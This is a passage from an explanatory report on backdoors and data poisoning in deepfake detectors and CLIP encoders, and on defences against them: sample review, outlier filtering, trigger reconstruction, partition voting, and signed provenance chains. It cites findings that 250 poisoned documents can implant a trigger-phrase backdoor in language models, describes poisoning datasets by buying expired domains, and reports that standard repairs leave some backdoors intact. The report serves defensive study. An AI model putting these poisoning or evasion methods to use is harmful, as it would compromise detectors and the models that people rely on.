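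| Study | Poisoning rate | Approximate number of poisoned items | False labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong | 5% | 47,000 faces | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 10% of videos | 72 genuine videos | No |
| *Where the Devil Hides*, clean-label test | 5% | Up to 1,000 images, plus up to 5,000 altered fakes | No |
| Han and colleagues | 2.78% | 1,300 images | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, dirty-label test | 0.5% to 2% | 240 to 950 images | Yes |
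| Sun and colleagues, clean-label test | 5% to 20% | 2,400 to 9,500 images | No |

Counting images can make an attack look harder than it is. Each training video in FaceForensics++ yielded about 500 faces, so 47,000 faces would come from fewer than 100 videos. Cao and Gong scattered their poisoned faces at random, and the same number of faces from a few videos might work less well because they would be so similar. But Liang and colleagues poisoned whole videos, and one contributor could supply 72 videos to a collection that accepts uploads.

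### Does the number matter more than the share?

Research on language models suggests that adding clean training data may not stop a backdoor, because the attack can depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In their tests, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

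When an existing model of fixed size was adapted, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of AI agents with hidden backdoors, likewise found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. So the figure of 250 does not apply generally, and the number needed seems to depend on the behaviour the attacker wants.

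If 250 images were enough for Cao and Gong's detector, the attacker would need under 0.03% of the training faces instead of 5%. But Souly and colleagues' finding about language models may not carry over directly to detectors. A trigger phrase is always the same string of characters, whereas cropping and compression can change a trigger in an image, and some image triggers are designed to differ from one image to the next. A language model also learns to continue text, while a detector learns only to tell real from fake. Souly and colleagues say that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not show that the backdoors survive the further training commercial models receive.

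In some experiments with models that process both images and text, image triggers were unreliable at low poisoning rates. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), triggers that worked poorly at a 1% rate became reliable at about 5%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of trigger failed completely at 0.1%. Lowering the rate in a dataset of fixed size also lowers the number of poisoned images, so the triggers could have failed because there were too few of these images, rather than because their share was too small.

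The detector studies have the same limitation, because those that varied the poisoning rate did so within one dataset, where the number and share of poisoned samples change together. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned faces fixed, for example at 500, and increase the clean faces from 10,000 to a million. Until someone runs that experiment, developers shouldn't rely on diluting poisoned data with clean data as a defence. The question matters less for small updates, because an attacker needs only 250 clips to poison 5% of a 5,000-clip update.

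### Compression, editing and cropping

A trigger has to survive whatever happens to the file on its way to the detector. *Where the Devil Hides* tested this on one of its detectors and found that the trigger withstood compression, added noise and cropping. Blurring weakened it quickly, and the strongest blur removed nearly all its effect. The paper reasonably argues that such heavy blurring is rare because it visibly damages the picture. An attacker also has no reason to blur their own fake. But the test did not include shrinking, which platforms often do to uploads and which averages neighbouring pixels much as blurring does.

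Other triggers still worked in similar tests. When Liang and colleagues compressed test images to a quality setting of 50, their trigger's score on SBI fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and changes to brightness and contrast had less effect. When Han and colleagues rotated test images by 10 degrees, a patch in the corner worked on only 11% of fakes because the rotation pushed most of it out of the frame, but triggers built into the face still worked on 98% or more.

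These tests applied one change at a time, but a video that passes through a messaging app and then a social network may be compressed and resized several times. Cao and Gong also stamped their grid in the corner of faces they had already cropped. A real attacker would have to add it to the full picture, positioned so that the detector's face extractor would include it at roughly the right place and size. The trigger would also have to survive the developer's preprocessing during training. An attacker who knows which extractor the developer uses could test for this in advance, but the experiments provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

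### Whether anyone would notice

People looking through the training data would spot some triggers easily and others hardly at all. Han and colleagues asked 22 people to pick out poisoned images. The participants flagged 61% of images with a white patch and 100% of those blended with a cartoon, but only 9% to 14% of those with triggers built into the face. They also flagged 2% of clean images. These percentages are all multiples of one in 44, so each method probably received only 44 judgements, and the gap between 2% and 9% may be only three images. In a larger study by Liang and colleagues, 74 people flagged 37% of fakes carrying the new trigger and 50% to 88% of those carrying older ones.

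Both studies asked people to look for signs of tampering, which probably made them more alert than an annotator working through thousands of images. Casual inspection therefore seems likely to miss a well-made trigger. These backdoors also survived several standard automated defences in their designers' own tests, which the next section examines.

Using a backdoor also risks exposing it. If a data provider sold triggers to many buyers, more triggered fakes would circulate, and people would recognise some as fake for other reasons, such as a denial by the person shown. An investigator who collected enough of these might notice that one detector kept missing fakes that others caught. Someone who used the backdoor only once or twice would run much less risk.

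### Whether a backdoor is worth the trouble

Most of the success rates come from detectors that did very well on a few public datasets, mainly FaceForensics++. None of the experiments attacked a commercial detector. *Where the Devil Hides* includes a harder test, in which detectors trained on FaceForensics++ were tested on Celeb-DF, and reports nearly 100% success for clean-label attacks. But those detectors were only 51% to 61% accurate on Celeb-DF before any poisoning. If they were already missing most fakes, as Cao and Gong's detectors did with unfamiliar ones, many of the triggered fakes would have passed without a trigger.

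The same point applies to detectors in use. BitMind's video detector missed 42% of the fakes in the company's own test, so someone with a single fake would have had a fair chance of getting it through unaltered. There are also easier ways to improve the odds than planting a backdoor, such as adding random noise or, easier still, using a new generator. Cao and Gong found that random noise people could hardly see stopped a common face extractor from finding a face in at least 80% of the images in one dataset.

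A backdoor makes more sense for attackers who need many fakes to pass over a long period, such as a fraud ring opening bank accounts, or who want to sell access. It works with fakes from generators whose output the detector normally catches, and it doesn't require a new attack on each file. But the attacker has to plant poisoned data months in advance, without knowing whether the developer will use it or will replace the detector soon afterwards. On this evidence, the most exposed developers are those who buy or crowdsource a large part of a small dataset and whose detectors protect something valuable. The threat to a detector trained on millions of items from many independent sources remains unproven.

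### Real incidents

None of the studies discussed here reports a backdoor in a deepfake detector outside a laboratory. The frauds that Kamel and colleagues describe, such as the 2024 video call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million, used deepfakes to deceive people. The attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and the false labels that spread through VirusTotal were real, but neither involved a trigger.

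The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant a backdoor in a detector. The owner of a detector that already misses four fakes in ten would have little reason to investigate one more miss caused by a backdoor.

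## Cleaning training data and testing models for backdoors

A backdoor may go unnoticed while a detector is in use, so developers can search the training data for poisoned samples and delete them before training. Anyone with the finished model can test it for a backdoor or try to remove one. Developers can also train the detector so that a small amount of poisoned data cannot change many verdicts, even if nobody finds it.

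A company that buys a finished detector usually has no access to the training data, so it can only test or repair the model. Most research on backdoor defences addresses that situation. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that nearly 60% of the methods work on a finished model and fewer than 5% on data before training. They think researchers are neglecting the stages at which a defence could help most.

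### Reviewing samples by hand

The simplest check is to have people look at a random sample of the training data. If a share p of the data is poisoned, the chance that n random samples include at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 59 items has just over a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned item. But reviewers must also recognise the poisoned item when they see it. In the test by Liang and colleagues, people flagged only 37% of images with the new trigger. At that rate, reviewers would need to check 161 items to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In general, if a share p of the data is poisoned and reviewers recognise a share r of poisoned items, the chance of catching at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − p × r)^n.

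| Poisoning rate | Samples needed if reviewers recognise every poisoned item | If they recognise 37% | If they recognise 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 161 | 427 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,618 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 81,000 | about 214,000 |

The 37% figure may be too high, because every image in that test was a fake and participants may have flagged some for traces of the face swap rather than for the trigger. The last column comes from a study, cited by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had been altered but still had correct labels.

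In the smaller study of triggers built into the face, reviewers also wrongly flagged 2% of clean images. At that rate, a review of 161 images with 5% poison would produce about three correct flags and three false ones, and someone would have to examine all six closely. Manual review is therefore a reasonable way to detect that a dataset is heavily poisoned, but it would not work when only 0.01% of the images are poisoned.

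### Finding poisoned samples automatically

Software can check every training sample for signs of a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried this on training data for CLIP in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. CLIP is a model that learns from captioned web images to turn any picture into a list of features. Many deepfake detectors add a small classifier to a pretrained CLIP image encoder, so poisoned CLIP training data could affect detectors whose own training data are clean.

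In their experiments, poisoning only 0.01% of the data, or about 230 of 2.3 million image-caption pairs, was enough to make one version of CLIP label every test image with a small patch added as a banana. Most other triggers needed about 0.1%. The models correctly classified only about 17% of ordinary test images, so the exact poisoning rates may not apply to the much larger CLIP models that developers download.

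To find the poisoned images, Huang and colleagues looked for local outliers, images that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours. One version of the method works like this:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data and use it to compute the features of every image.
2. Draw a random batch of, say, 1,024 images.
3. For each image, measure the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch.
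4. Divide that distance by the same measurement for each of its 16 neighbours, and average the results.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

An ordinary image scores about 1. If an image is 0.6 away from its 16th-nearest neighbour, but each of its neighbours is only 0.2 away from its own 16th-nearest neighbour, the image scores 3 and is suspect.

The method depends on poisoned images being rare within a batch. Images with the same trigger have similar features, far from those of clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch will seldom contain more than one poisoned image, so that image's nearest neighbours are clean and distant. At 5%, the batch would contain about 51, and each could have 16 poisoned neighbours close by. Huang and colleagues report that local outlier methods still worked at rates up to 10%, but a developer who suspects heavy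 poisoning would be wise to try smaller batches too.

With one type of CLIP encoder, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. Results were less consistent with a second type, falling to 71% for a clean-label attack, although that attack rarely worked. Huang and colleagues suggest using the first type to clean the data, whichever type the developer ultimately wants to train. When they deleted the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained, the attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers, with little loss of accuracy. Checking a dataset of this size took 15 minutes on four processors, but the method also needs two training runs, each of which took about 100 processor-hours.

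It is unclear how well this would work on a deepfake detector's own training set. CLIP learns from varied captions, which spread images widely across its feature space. Training a detector on two labels pulls images towards two groups, and a genuine face with a clean-label trigger may fall well inside the "real" group. A developer could compute the features with CLIP instead, but those features might not capture a trigger too faint to matter for captions.

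### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

Many cleaning methods compare the training data with a reference set of images known to be clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues list methods that need between 100 and 10,000 such images, and cite evidence that several of them fail when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. Their method, SAGE, needs 22 verified images in its standard test, but two of these must be confirmed poisons.

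SAGE starts with a feature extractor, trained on a separate dataset to place images of the same kind close together. It compares each unverified image with all 22 verified ones and gives more weight to the verified images that are more similar. The unverified image's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the two poisoned images. If the poisoned images have a combined weight of 6 and the 20 clean images have 4, the score is 0.6. The developer deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

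Han, Atefi and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos of ten kinds of object. Against targeted attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors. It cut their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, and a backdoor that worked on 46% of fakes would still be useful to a fraudster.

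The two confirmed poisoned images may be hard to get. If 1% of the data is poisoned, as in the backdoor tests, and reviewers recognise 14% of poisoned images, they would have to check an average of about 1,400 random images to find two. SAGE therefore makes most sense after an investigation has found some poisoned files and the developer wants to find the rest.

SAGE wrongly deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han, Atefi and colleagues picked its clean examples at random, compared with around 200 when they took two from each class. A deepfake detector has only two classes, but its "real" class covers many cameras, lighting conditions and levels of compression, so two genuine examples would probably not represent them all. The researchers did not test SAGE on deepfakes, or against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisoned images differ from one another.

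### Testing a finished model

A buyer without the training data can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for customers who pay an outside company to adapt CLIP. The tester needs full access to the model's parameters, a list of classes the attacker might have targeted, and about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task.

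For each class, the software searches for a single faint pattern that, when added to all the images, makes the model assign them to that class. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. The software then measures how well the pattern works on other images and how easy it was to find. A backdoor should make one class much easier to reach than the others, so the software flags the model if one class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

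With 50 candidate classes, the test judged 47 of 50 models correctly. To repair a model, Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed pattern to images, labeled the images correctly, and briefly trained the model on them. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10% and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The test cannot work in this form on a deepfake detector, because the detector has only two classes. Any two different numbers are each exactly one standard deviation from their average, so neither "real" nor "fake" can reach the threshold of two. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) identified this limitation in earlier methods that reconstruct triggers. The paper's alternative measures how well a pattern reconstructed from some images transfers to others, and compares the result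 with a fixed threshold instead of with other classes. It needs neither the training set nor a clean model for comparison.

Finding a pattern that fools a detector does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues note that reconstruction methods can produce noise that would fool a clean model too. This could be common with deepfake detectors, since small changes to an image often fool them even without a backdoor. A buyer who finds such a pattern should ask the supplier for a detector of the same design trained on different data. If the pattern fools both detectors, it probably exploits a general weakness.

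### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found what may be an accidental backdoor while looking for outliers in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images that they had not poisoned. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption. They made up about 0.03% of the data, a larger share than the researchers had needed to plant a backdoor deliberately.

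They then reconstructed a trigger for the caption from each of two models, their own CLIP model trained on CC3M and a publicly released OpenCLIP model trained on the larger CC12M dataset. When they added these triggers to unrelated photos, their own model classified 92% of the photos as the birthday cake, and the OpenCLIP model classified 99% that way.

Huang and colleagues conclude that both models contain an unintentional backdoor. The repeated images make this plausible, but general weaknesses in the models could also explain the result. A stronger test would be to reconstruct patterns for captions that appear only once and check whether those patterns work less well.

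A pattern like this could affect a deepfake detector built on the released model, even though it has nothing to do with faces. If adding the pattern gives every picture similar features, the classifier on top may give them all the same verdict. Someone with access to the detector could find out whether that verdict is "real". Nobody in these studies has tried this, but a developer can't assume that a downloaded encoder is free of backdoors just because its makers are honest.

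### Removing a backdoor

Removal methods try to disable a backdoor while keeping the model. In fine-pruning, the owner runs clean images through the model, records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds, and deletes the neurons that respond least. The owner then trains the remaining network on clean data to restore any lost accuracy. This method relies on having clean data and on the backdoor using neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images.

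*Where the Devil Hides* and Liang and colleagues each tested fine-pruning and three other methods on a deepfake detector they had backdoored:

- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on clean data, in the hope that it will forget the trigger.
- *Distillation* trains the backdoored model to imitate a copy that has already been fine-tuned.
- *Unlearning* picks out the training images that the model learned fastest, which are often the poisoned ones, and reverses the training on them.

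The table shows how often the attack in *Where the Devil Hides* succeeded before and after each method. The last column gives Liang and colleagues' variant of AUC, in which 0.5 means the trigger has no effect.

| Method | Clean-label attack success | Accuracy after clean-label attack | Dirty-label attack success | Liang and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.85 |
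| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0.83 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 0.85 |
| Distillation | 94.5% | 97.3% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 84.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 0.81 |

None of the methods came close to removing either backdoor, and fine-tuning slightly increased the success of the clean-label attack. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed high, so an owner could run any of these repairs, check the detector's accuracy, and wrongly conclude it was safe.

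### Why the repairs failed

*Where the Devil Hides* suggests that the repairs failed because they were designed for general image classification, not deepfake detection, and because the new trigger has properties that may help it escape them. Neither study tested these explanations, which the researchers could have done by trying the same repairs on an older trigger in the same detector. If the repairs removed the older trigger, the new trigger would be the cause of the earlier failure, and if they failed again, the cause would more likely be the task.

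The fine-pruning test removed 99% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, but the detector still classified 89% of fakes with the trigger as real. The backdoor therefore cannot have depended mainly on inactive neurons. It probably used some of the neurons the detector needs for ordinary faces.

Distillation had a simpler problem. The backdoored detector learned from a fine-tuned copy, but fine-tuning had left the backdoor almost fully working, so learning from the copy would have preserved the detector's response to the trigger.

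### What the removal tests leave out

Each study tested repairs on only one detector and used standard settings, which for three of the four methods included clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Better settings might have made the repairs more effective. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their own attacks were hard to stop. But the tests made repair easier by giving the owner clean data. A buyer might have none, or might have data they wrongly believe is clean.

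The four methods are also fairly old, dating from 2021 or earlier. Neither study tested reconstructing the trigger and using it to repair the model, as Jindal and colleagues later did with CLIP, or deleting suspicious data and retraining from scratch. If a developer can identify a bad source, retraining without it is probably safer than repairing the model, although it costs more.

Another untested option is to lightly blur every upload before scoring it, since blur weakens the trigger in *Where the Devil Hides*. But detectors often rely on fine detail, and the study did not measure how much blurring would reduce their accuracy on ordinary fakes. An attacker who knew about the blurring could also design a trigger to survive it.

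### Screening incoming files for triggers

If a model's owner suspects a backdoor but cannot remove it, software can check each incoming file for triggers. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method that covers small parts of an image one at a time and measures how much CLIP's features change. If covering one region has an unusually large effect, the software replaces that region with generated content. In the best case, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 1%.

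This approach is poorly suited to deepfake detection. It looks for a trigger in a limited region, whereas the faint triggers designed for deepfake detectors can spread across the face. Filling in a region also adds synthetic content to a genuine photo, which the detector might then correctly flag as altered. The owner could still use the search step to find suspicious images and send them, unchanged, to a human reviewer.

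*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect triggers in audio by making some changes that preserve a recording's content and others that destroy it, then checking whether the model's answer changes. A trigger can make the answer unusually fragile under mild changes, or unusually stable when the content is gone. Across seven attacks, a recording with a trigger looked more suspicious than a clean one about 98% of the time. The method needs only the model's final answers, so a customer could use it on a detector run by another company. But Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks such as recognising speakers and spoken commands, and genuine recordings may behave differently in a fake-speech detector, which has only two possible answers.

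### Limiting the damage by partition voting

Partition voting limits the damage from poisoned training samples without trying to find them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate slices and train one model on each. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each sample to a slice based on its content. All the models then vote on how to classify a new file, and the majority decides. A poisoned sample added to the data lands in only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

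Suppose a developer trains 250 models, and they vote 180 to 70 that a video is fake. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 110 by two, so 55 changes tie the vote at 125 each. An attacker who wants the verdict "real" therefore needs at least 55 poisoned samples if ties count as "real", and 56 if they count as "fake".

The attacker may need fewer samples if they can alter existing ones instead of adding new ones. An altered sample can move to a different slice, which changes both the slice it left and the one it joined, so in the worst case 28 altered samples could change 56 votes.

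These numbers are small compared with the attacks in the backdoor studies. Poisoning 5% of 100,000 images means 5,000 poisoned images, about 90 times as many as the vote can withstand. With 400 images in each slice, each model would train on an average of 20 poisoned images. The attack might still fail, but the method could no longer guarantee that it would. A poisoning rate of 0.01% would mean only ten poisoned images. If the attacker had added them, the vote could fall no further than 170 to 80.

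The guarantee also varies from file to file. If the models vote 130 to 120, five poisoned samples may be enough to change the verdict. Partition voting therefore gives the least protection for fakes that the detector is unsure about.

### What the guarantee costs

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the verdicts on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples. On the photos in CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the same share against only nine. Deepfake detection depends on subtle traces, so it is likely to be at least as hard as CIFAR-10. The owner must also run every model on every file.

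Later versions of partition voting make better use of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several models, in a pattern that strengthens the guarantee. Levine and Feizi also designed a version that defends only against false labels, training every model on all the images but only its own slice of the labels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already close to the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is right and the individual models learn as much as possible from few samples.

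A developer could train better models on small slices by starting them all from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP. But a backdoor in the encoder could then affect all 250 votes, and the guarantee would not cover it. The same is true of any shared preprocessing code.

Partition voting can protect against both backdoors and poisoning without a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would not work on a clean model. Some triggers for deepfake detectors may break this assumption. The clean-label trigger in *Where the Devil Hides* was trained partly to mislead an existing detector, so it might fool some clean models too.

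For deepfakes, it would make sense to assign data to slices by contributor instead of by image. Scattering the frames of one contributor's videos across the slices would let that contributor influence every model. If all of a contributor's files go into the same slice, the contributor can change only one vote, so an attacker in the example above would need 55 separate contributor accounts. This works only if the platform makes it hard for one person to open many accounts, and grouping files this way might make the slices less varied.

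### How far to trust published results

Researchers have tested most defences only under easy conditions. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the papers they reviewed used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Few tested clean-label attacks, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

The reviewers then tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photos, only Meta-Sift kept accuracy high and nearly eliminated the backdoors. The others left the backdoors working or ruined the model. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, Meta-Sift reduced average accuracy to about 12%. In the SAGE study, it found at most 105 of 500 poisoned images, but the researchers used it to pick out bad data, and it is mainly meant to select a small clean set.

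Distillation results from other tasks can transfer poorly to deepfake detectors. In the reviewers' tests on CIFAR-100, distillation reduced average attack success to between 20% and 33%. In *Where the Devil Hides*, attack success after distillation was 94.5%. The attacks were different, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but an owner who relied on the CIFAR-100 results would have greatly underestimated the risk.

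Defences can also reduce a model's accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-100 with no poisoned data, average accuracy ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the defence. The reviewers used each method's default settings, which they say probably made several perform worse than they could have. But most owners would have a similar problem, because they could not tune a defence against a trigger they had never seen.

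Abad and colleagues also tested methods that look for backdoors in finished models. The methods often found simple triggers, such as a patch, but missed a successful clean-label backdoor. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe, especially if the supplier knew which test the buyer would use.

Owners can get better evidence by testing defences on their own detectors. They could plant backdoors with several kinds of trigger in a private copy and check whether the defence finds or removes them. They should also run the defence on a clean copy to measure false alarms and lost accuracy. A defence that fails these tests is not worth relying on, though passing them would not guarantee protection against an unfamiliar trigger.

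Combining defences that fail for different reasons also helps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, calls redundant defences a critical lesson of the programme and says that detection and mitigation both remain difficult. For a deepfake detector, developers could combine an outlier check on new data with a limit on each contributor's influence. The check might catch a large group of similar poisoned files, and the limit would still apply to any files the check missed.

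## Provenance records, hashes and signatures for data and models

A provenance record sets out where data or a model came from, what people did to it and who approved the result. An outlier check looks for signs of poisoning in a file's contents, whereas a developer with a provenance record can notice a swapped image or a flipped label without knowing anything about triggers, because the file no longer matches the record. This relies on cryptographic hashes, Merkle trees and digital signatures.

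### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can save an image's hash today and recompute it next year, and if the two match, the image has not changed.

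A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the developer saved the hash, and it is reliable only if attackers cannot alter the saved hash. If an attacker can replace both an image and the hash stored beside it, the new hash will match the new image and the check will not detect the change.

A Merkle tree protects a whole dataset with one hash. Software hashes every file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a simplified example with four images, A to D, two-digit numbers stand in for real hashes. Each pair is combined by multiplying the left number by 31 and the right number by 17, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

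| | Original | After someone changes image C |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of images A, B, C and D | 12, 45, 70, 88 | 12, 45, 24, 88 |
| Hash of A and B together | 37 | 37 |
| Hash of C and D together | 66 | 40 |
| Root | 69 | 27 |

With two-digit numbers, an attacker could easily find another image that gives 70. A real tree works the same way but uses SHA-256, which makes finding a match impractical. The developer has to guard only the root, and can locate a change by comparing the old and new trees from the top down. This takes about 20 steps for 933,000 faces, the size of Cao and Gong's training set. If the hash for each image also covers its label, a flipped label changes the root too.

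A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not when, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Sigstore, a signing system described in *Sentry* (2025), ties each signature to the signer's login account and records it in a public log, so misuse leaves a trace.

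A matching hash therefore proves that data have not changed since the hash was computed, and a valid signature proves that a particular party approved them. Neither proves that the data were sound to begin with. This limitation matters for two kinds of poisoning.

### Poisoning through expired web links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy or copyright keep their maintainers from distributing the images, so each developer downloads them separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can put any image at the old address, and the list will still pair it with the original caption.

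In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of poisoning a dataset by buying domains that its image links point to. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.17% of VGG Face and 0.61% of FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity faces. The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks using this method and found none.

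To measure the effect of poisoning, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. This shows a practical way to poison the kind of encoder that many detectors build on. The chosen images were of ordinary objects, however, so the experiment does not show that the method could change a deepfake detector's verdict.

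Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer publishes one for each image and the download software discards any image that doesn't match. When Carlini and colleagues began, only the face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes, and few people used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about 75% of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

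Rejecting every image that fails a hash check can discard usable data. Of the 3.3 million images listed in the dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, although most of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes like these, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match an original image's perceptual hash.

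The check also cannot detect changes made before the maintainer computed the hashes. By April 2022, five months after the release of LAION-400M, about 175 million of its images had changed noticeably. Carlini and colleagues had no original files for comparison, so hashes published later may describe images that had already changed. A deepfake benchmark that distributes its own files avoids most of these problems because its maintainers can publish one root hash on the day of release, which every later copy should match.

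### Data poisoned before anyone signs it

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can vandalise an article just before the snapshot reaches it, and the bad text stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Without accounting for limits such as bans on suspicious accounts, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Hashing the snapshot would not help, since the hash would cover the vandalised text.

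A dishonest supplier can get poisoned data past hash and signature checks even more easily. Suppose a vendor sells 20,000 face images and has added a trigger to 1,000 of the genuine ones, as in the clean-label test in *Where the Devil Hides*. If the vendor then hashes the images and signs the root, the buyer's hash and signature checks will all succeed, and they would fail if someone removed the poisoned images.

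The signature still has some value after the buyer discovers the poison. It rules out tampering in transit and makes it hard for the vendor to deny having supplied the images. If the buyer has recorded which detectors were trained on that dataset, the buyer can also tell which ones to withdraw. But the signature identifies who approved the images, who may not be the person who poisoned them, since the vendor could have bought them in good faith.

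### What an attacker can do at each unsigned stage

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, examined a training pipeline without signatures. The model was a small neural network that sorted Melbourne street recordings into six vehicle types. About 260 of the 9,600 clips were of trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck clips in the training set to "car" and left the audio unchanged. Over three training runs, the model classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

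Overall accuracy can fall by no more than the target group's share of the test items. If one generator made 3% of a detector's test set, missing all of that generator's fakes would lower overall accuracy by at most three percentage points.

However, Dahme's figures are not quite consistent. Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall. The original model may already have been getting many trucks wrong, for example by calling them buses. If so, the false labels did less damage than the 95.7% suggests. The 48 clips were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, so the result is weak evidence of what flipping 0.5% of the labels would do in a larger or more balanced dataset.

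Dahme then rated how exposed each unsigned stage is to false labels and to backdoors. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. The second column adds the equivalent stage for a deepfake detector.

| Unsigned stage in Dahme's pipeline | Equivalent for a deepfake detector | Exposure to false labels | Exposure to backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | Source images, videos and speech | Low | High |
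| Label files | Real and fake labels | High | Low |
| List of processed files | List of face crops and their labels | High | High |
| Code that turns sound into spectrograms | Code that finds and crops faces | Low | High |
| Division into training and test sets | The same | High | Medium |
| Saved model | The same | Not applicable | High |

Dahme proposes that whoever runs a stage sign its output, and that the software for the next stage check the signature before using the files. The training script computes the dataset's Merkle root and stops if it does not match the expected value. Dahme overstates the case by calling defences of this kind the only reliable ones. Dahme's own comparison of safeguards shows that checking accuracy separately for each class would also have revealed the false labels. And a compromised annotation vendor, one of the attackers Dahme considers, could sign the false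 labels.

### Following one detector through a signed chain

For example, a small company might build a face detector from a public CLIP encoder and 100,000 images. When a batch of source media arrives, the company's software hashes each original file and records its source, date and contributor, and an employee signs the batch. Some files carry content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and later edits. These can extend the record to before the file arrived, but according to the NSA guidance, they don't establish whether the content is true.

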